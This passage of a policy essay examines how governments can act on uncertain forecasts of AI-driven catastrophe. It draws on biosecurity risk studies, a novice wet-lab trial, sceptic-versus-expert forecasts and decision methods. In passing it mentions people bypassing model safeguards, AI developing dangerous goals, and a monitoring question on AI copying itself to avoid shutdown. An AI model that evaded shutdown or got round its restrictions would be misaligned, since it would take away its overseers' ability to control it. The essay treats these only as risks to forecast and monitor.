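One safeguard is a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The other is a set of measures to stop people from bypassing the restrictions on AI models. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, these include keeping the most capable models' weights (the numbers that make up the model) private. Together, the safeguards cut the risk by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4%.

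The 68% reduction would be right even if every probability in the table were ten times too high, because the error would cancel out. The absolute benefit would change, however. At the risk dashboard's rate of $2.2 million per death, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points is worth at least $1.9 billion a year in this scenario, but only a tenth of that if the probabilities are ten times too high. Estimates like these are therefore better for choosing safeguards than for deciding how much to spend. The error cancels only if it affects the estimates with and without safeguards by the same factor, and experts could also be too optimistic about the safeguards. The 0.4% also doesn't show which of the two safeguards a government should introduce first.

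Researchers have since tested part of the reasoning. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched top virologists on the test, which most participants hadn't expected until after 2030. Taken at face value, the median expert's answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. But the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI models from summer 2025, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 77 forecasters had predicted a median of 27% for the group with AI, and that virologists had predicted 40%.

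The forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help novices, whereas participants in the earlier study had underestimated AI's test scores. A model's ability to answer virologists' questions is apparently a weaker sign of danger than the forecasters thought. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who replied again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was appropriate, because only four or five people in each group succeeded, and newer models may help more. No trial can confirm the 0.2%, but this one tested an assumption behind it, which is not possible for most estimates of extinction.

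### Finding out where people disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute chose them because they disagreed, and staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, suggested some of the concerned experts. The groups' median estimates therefore don't represent any wider group, but they are useful for seeing which beliefs the two sides share.

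| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being. Both sides expected powerful AI this century, so a government wouldn't settle the argument by commissioning better forecasts of when it will arrive. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also reasoned from different starting points: the sceptics from the world's usually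 slow pace of change, and the concerned group from what happened to large animals after humans arrived on their continents.

The estimates had started at 0.10% and 25%, so the discussions barely narrowed the gap. One of the best questions that will resolve by 2030 is whether independent testers will find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, so a government that postpones a decision until 2030 in the hope that the two sides will agree will probably be disappointed.

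It can instead look for measures that both sides would accept. In the threshold example, a risk of 0.12% doesn't justify even the measure that costs 20, but it does justify any measure that has the same effect and costs less than 12. Making a safeguard cheaper may do more to produce agreement than arguing further about the probability.

### Choosing what to monitor

A monitoring programme needs events that would change people's estimates and also have a reasonable chance of happening. McCaslin and colleagues measured this as value of information. In a simplified version, suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2%, and one possible warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing. The estimate would rise to 11% if the sign appeared and fall to 1% if it didn't, so the average change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 percentage points. Another sign that would also raise the estimate to 11%, but had only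 a 1% chance of appearing, would produce an average change of about 0.18 points.

Eight superforecasters judged some of the questions from the interviews with experts, along with popular questions about AI from two forecasting sites. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. One of the best was whether AI systems in some country will shut large numbers of people out of elections, housing, jobs or their own bank accounts. It scored 3.6% of the value of knowing whether AI will cause extinction, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. Most people who write questions for forecasting sites aren't trying to find early signs of extinction, so the comparison shows a gap in what the sites cover more than a lack of skill. The factor of nine could change a lot in a larger study, because it rests on quick judgments about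 small probabilities by only eight people.

Value of information alone doesn't show whether a warning sign would help with a decision. In the example, the first warning sign would move the estimate from 2% to either 11% or 1%. A government that would adopt a measure at any risk above 0.2% would act in both cases, so it has no reason to wait for the sign. If its threshold were 1.5%, it would act at 11% but not at 1%, so its decision would depend on the sign. Officials should therefore start with the decision they might change, then look for events that would move the estimate across its threshold.

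Governments also need warning signs that both superforecasters and experts recognise. The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while the experts gave more weight to advanced AI abilities and to whether developers had made AI do what people intend. A government that watches only for harm may get no warning until people have died, but if it watches only for abilities, half of its advisers may see no reason to act on the warning.

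### Deciding without a single probability

Specialists sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that experts on AI and biology were uncertain about timing and had no reliable baseline for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous work. They still agreed on layers of defence, including access controls on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

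Robust decision-making is a method that researchers at RAND developed for problems where the parties can't agree on a model or on probabilities. Analysts test each option under many different assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and then try to improve it. They often measure an option by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available option under the same assumptions.

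Take a loss of 100,000 units again and two measures. The mild one costs 20 and removes 10% of the risk, and the strict one costs 300 and removes half. Adding each option's cost to the expected loss that remains gives these regrets:

| Option | If the risk is 0.12% | If it is 1% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Mild measure | 8 | 120 | 920 |
| Strict measure | 240 | 0 | 0 |

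If the analyst considers risks up to 1%, the mild measure has the smallest worst-case regret, at 120. If the analyst also includes the experts' 3%, the strict measure does, at 240. The analyst doesn't have to choose a single probability, but the result depends on whether the table includes the experts' estimate.

The precautionary principle requires a similar judgment. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but officials still have to decide which threats are credible enough to count. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, although it would also be irreversible. A precaution can also increase other risks. A government that delays a powerful AI system may prevent one disaster,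 but it may also delay a vaccine that would have stopped another.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. In terms of the threshold, this means that a policy's other benefits must cover its whole cost. This rule is good for finding policies that nearly everyone can support, but Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts don't justify requiring every policy to meet it, because it gives no weight to reductions in existential risk. It would rule out the measure that costs 20 if reducing the risk were its only benefit, although the measure is worth adopting at both of the tournament's medians. One of their readers asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. A government that adopted both requirements would have fewer policies to choose from, and would have to decide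 what to do when none met both.

### Tests to apply before relying on an estimate

Someone who has an unscored estimate and a decision to make can work through these questions:

1. **Does the decision have to come before research could answer the question?** If not, it is better to pay for the research.
2. **Does the estimate match the decision?** It should cover the harm that the measure would reduce, over the same period, and assume that nobody has taken the measure yet.
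3. **Do serious estimates fall on both sides of the threshold?** If they are all on one side, more work on the probability won't change the decision.
4. **Is there evidence that the measure works, beyond its supporters' opinion?** A trial or a small pilot may be possible even when nobody can test the probability of catastrophe.
5. **Would the choice be the same if the estimate were ten times too high or too low?** If not, the decision-maker is relying on particular people's judgment and should say whose, and why.
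6. **Could the people who bear the cost examine the reasons?** A percentage without an explanation fails this test, whoever gave it.
7. **What would reverse the decision, and who is watching for it?** A measure that is easy to undo needs less evidence than a permanent one.

Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA does well on most of these. Inspectors can place fake orders to see whether companies catch them, and screening also protects against attackers who don't use AI. A ban on releasing the weights of powerful AI models is harder to judge. The biological-risk study included keeping weights private among its safeguards, but Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI may increase the danger, and researchers would lose models they now rely on. A government could lift the ban later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Waiting for better evidence before imposing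 a ban is therefore also a risk. Whether it is worth taking depends on how likely the next few models are to be dangerous, which researchers can test far more directly than the chance of extinction.
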